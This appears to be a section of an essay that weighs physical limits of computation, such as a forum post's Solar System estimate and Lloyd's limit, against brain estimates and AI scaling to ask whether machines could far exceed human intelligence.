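*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests judging human intelligence on an absolute scale, from zero to what is physically possible, instead of only comparing people with other animals. Operations per second may seem a natural measure for that scale, and a forum post, *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, used it explicitly. The author imagined a computer that captured all the Sun's power and ran at the temperature of deep space, and calculated a limit of 1.47 × 10^49 erasures per second, about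 10^22 times the author's estimate for all living people combined. The author concluded that the limit of computation, "and therefore intelligence", is far above humanity's.

The calculation has faults in both directions. The author assumed that each synapse updates 500 times per second, hundreds of times the average firing rate. Readers pointed out that reversible computing could exceed the limit, and the author agreed. One reader also calculated that a machine radiating the Sun's power at 4 kelvin would need a radius of about 15% of a light-year. The weakest part is the inference from the calculation to the conclusion, which correcting the numbers would not fix.

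More operations help much more with some problems than with others, and they barely help with exhaustive searches like the ones Bremermann considered. The benchmark results in the last section suggest that AI ability rises with the logarithm of training computation, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. If that pattern continued, a millionfold increase would give only twice the gain of a thousandfold one. Nobody has tested the pattern for increases anywhere near a factor of 10^34.

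Raw speed is also useless without the right program. Cannell thinks AI has for some time been limited mainly by knowledge of algorithms rather than by operations per second, and that his thousand graphics processors would already be enough if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets.

Merkle argued that if all humanity could solve a problem by concentrating on it, one computer that could do the thinking of a billion people could solve it too. Such a computer might not achieve what he expected, because some work, such as a drug trial, takes months however quickly someone can think about the results. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* examines a similar argument about AI and technology. It describes very rapid AI improvement as plausible once AI can do all of AI research, but expresses less confidence that a shortage of highly skilled workers is the main thing holding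 technology back.

There is still a good argument that the headroom matters. The human brain is proof that 1.4 kilograms of matter running on 20 watts can have human-level intelligence. Once someone writes a program that does a brain's work with a known number of operations per second, Merkle's reply to Donaldson applies, and a more powerful machine can run more copies of the program or run one copy faster. The ratio of operations then measures how much more work the machine can do, but not how much more intelligent it is.

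When the limit is very high, this argument holds despite the uncertain conversion rates. At 300,000 logical operations per synaptic operation, Merkle's upper figure becomes 3 × 10^21 logical operations per second. Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter with the mass of a brain is about 5 × 10^18 times higher. The heat limit leaves much less room at 20 watts, but a 65-megawatt data centre uses more power than three million brains. Unless the brain does something that no computer can do, as Penrose believed, it is hard to see why physics would limit machines to the human level.

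*From AGI to ASI* reaches the same conclusion for practical reasons. AI systems can have much larger working memories than people, take in information faster, and copy themselves exactly, including everything they have learned. These advantages grow with computing power, so the authors think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, especially if many systems work together. They expect diminishing returns or hard limits on computing to determine where it plateaus.

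*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is more optimistic about software. It estimates that training a language model takes very roughly 100,000 times as much computation as a person uses by adulthood, and argues that the best possible algorithms are probably far more efficient than the brain's. If so, AI could improve a lot without new hardware.

The factor of 100,000 looks high now. A training budget of 10^26 FLOPs, the ceiling for most of the Claude models released in 2026, is only about 100 times what a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in 30 years. Using Merkle's lowest figure for the brain raises the ratio to 10,000. Even so, the brain evolved under constraints that make it unlikely to be the most efficient learner that physics allows.
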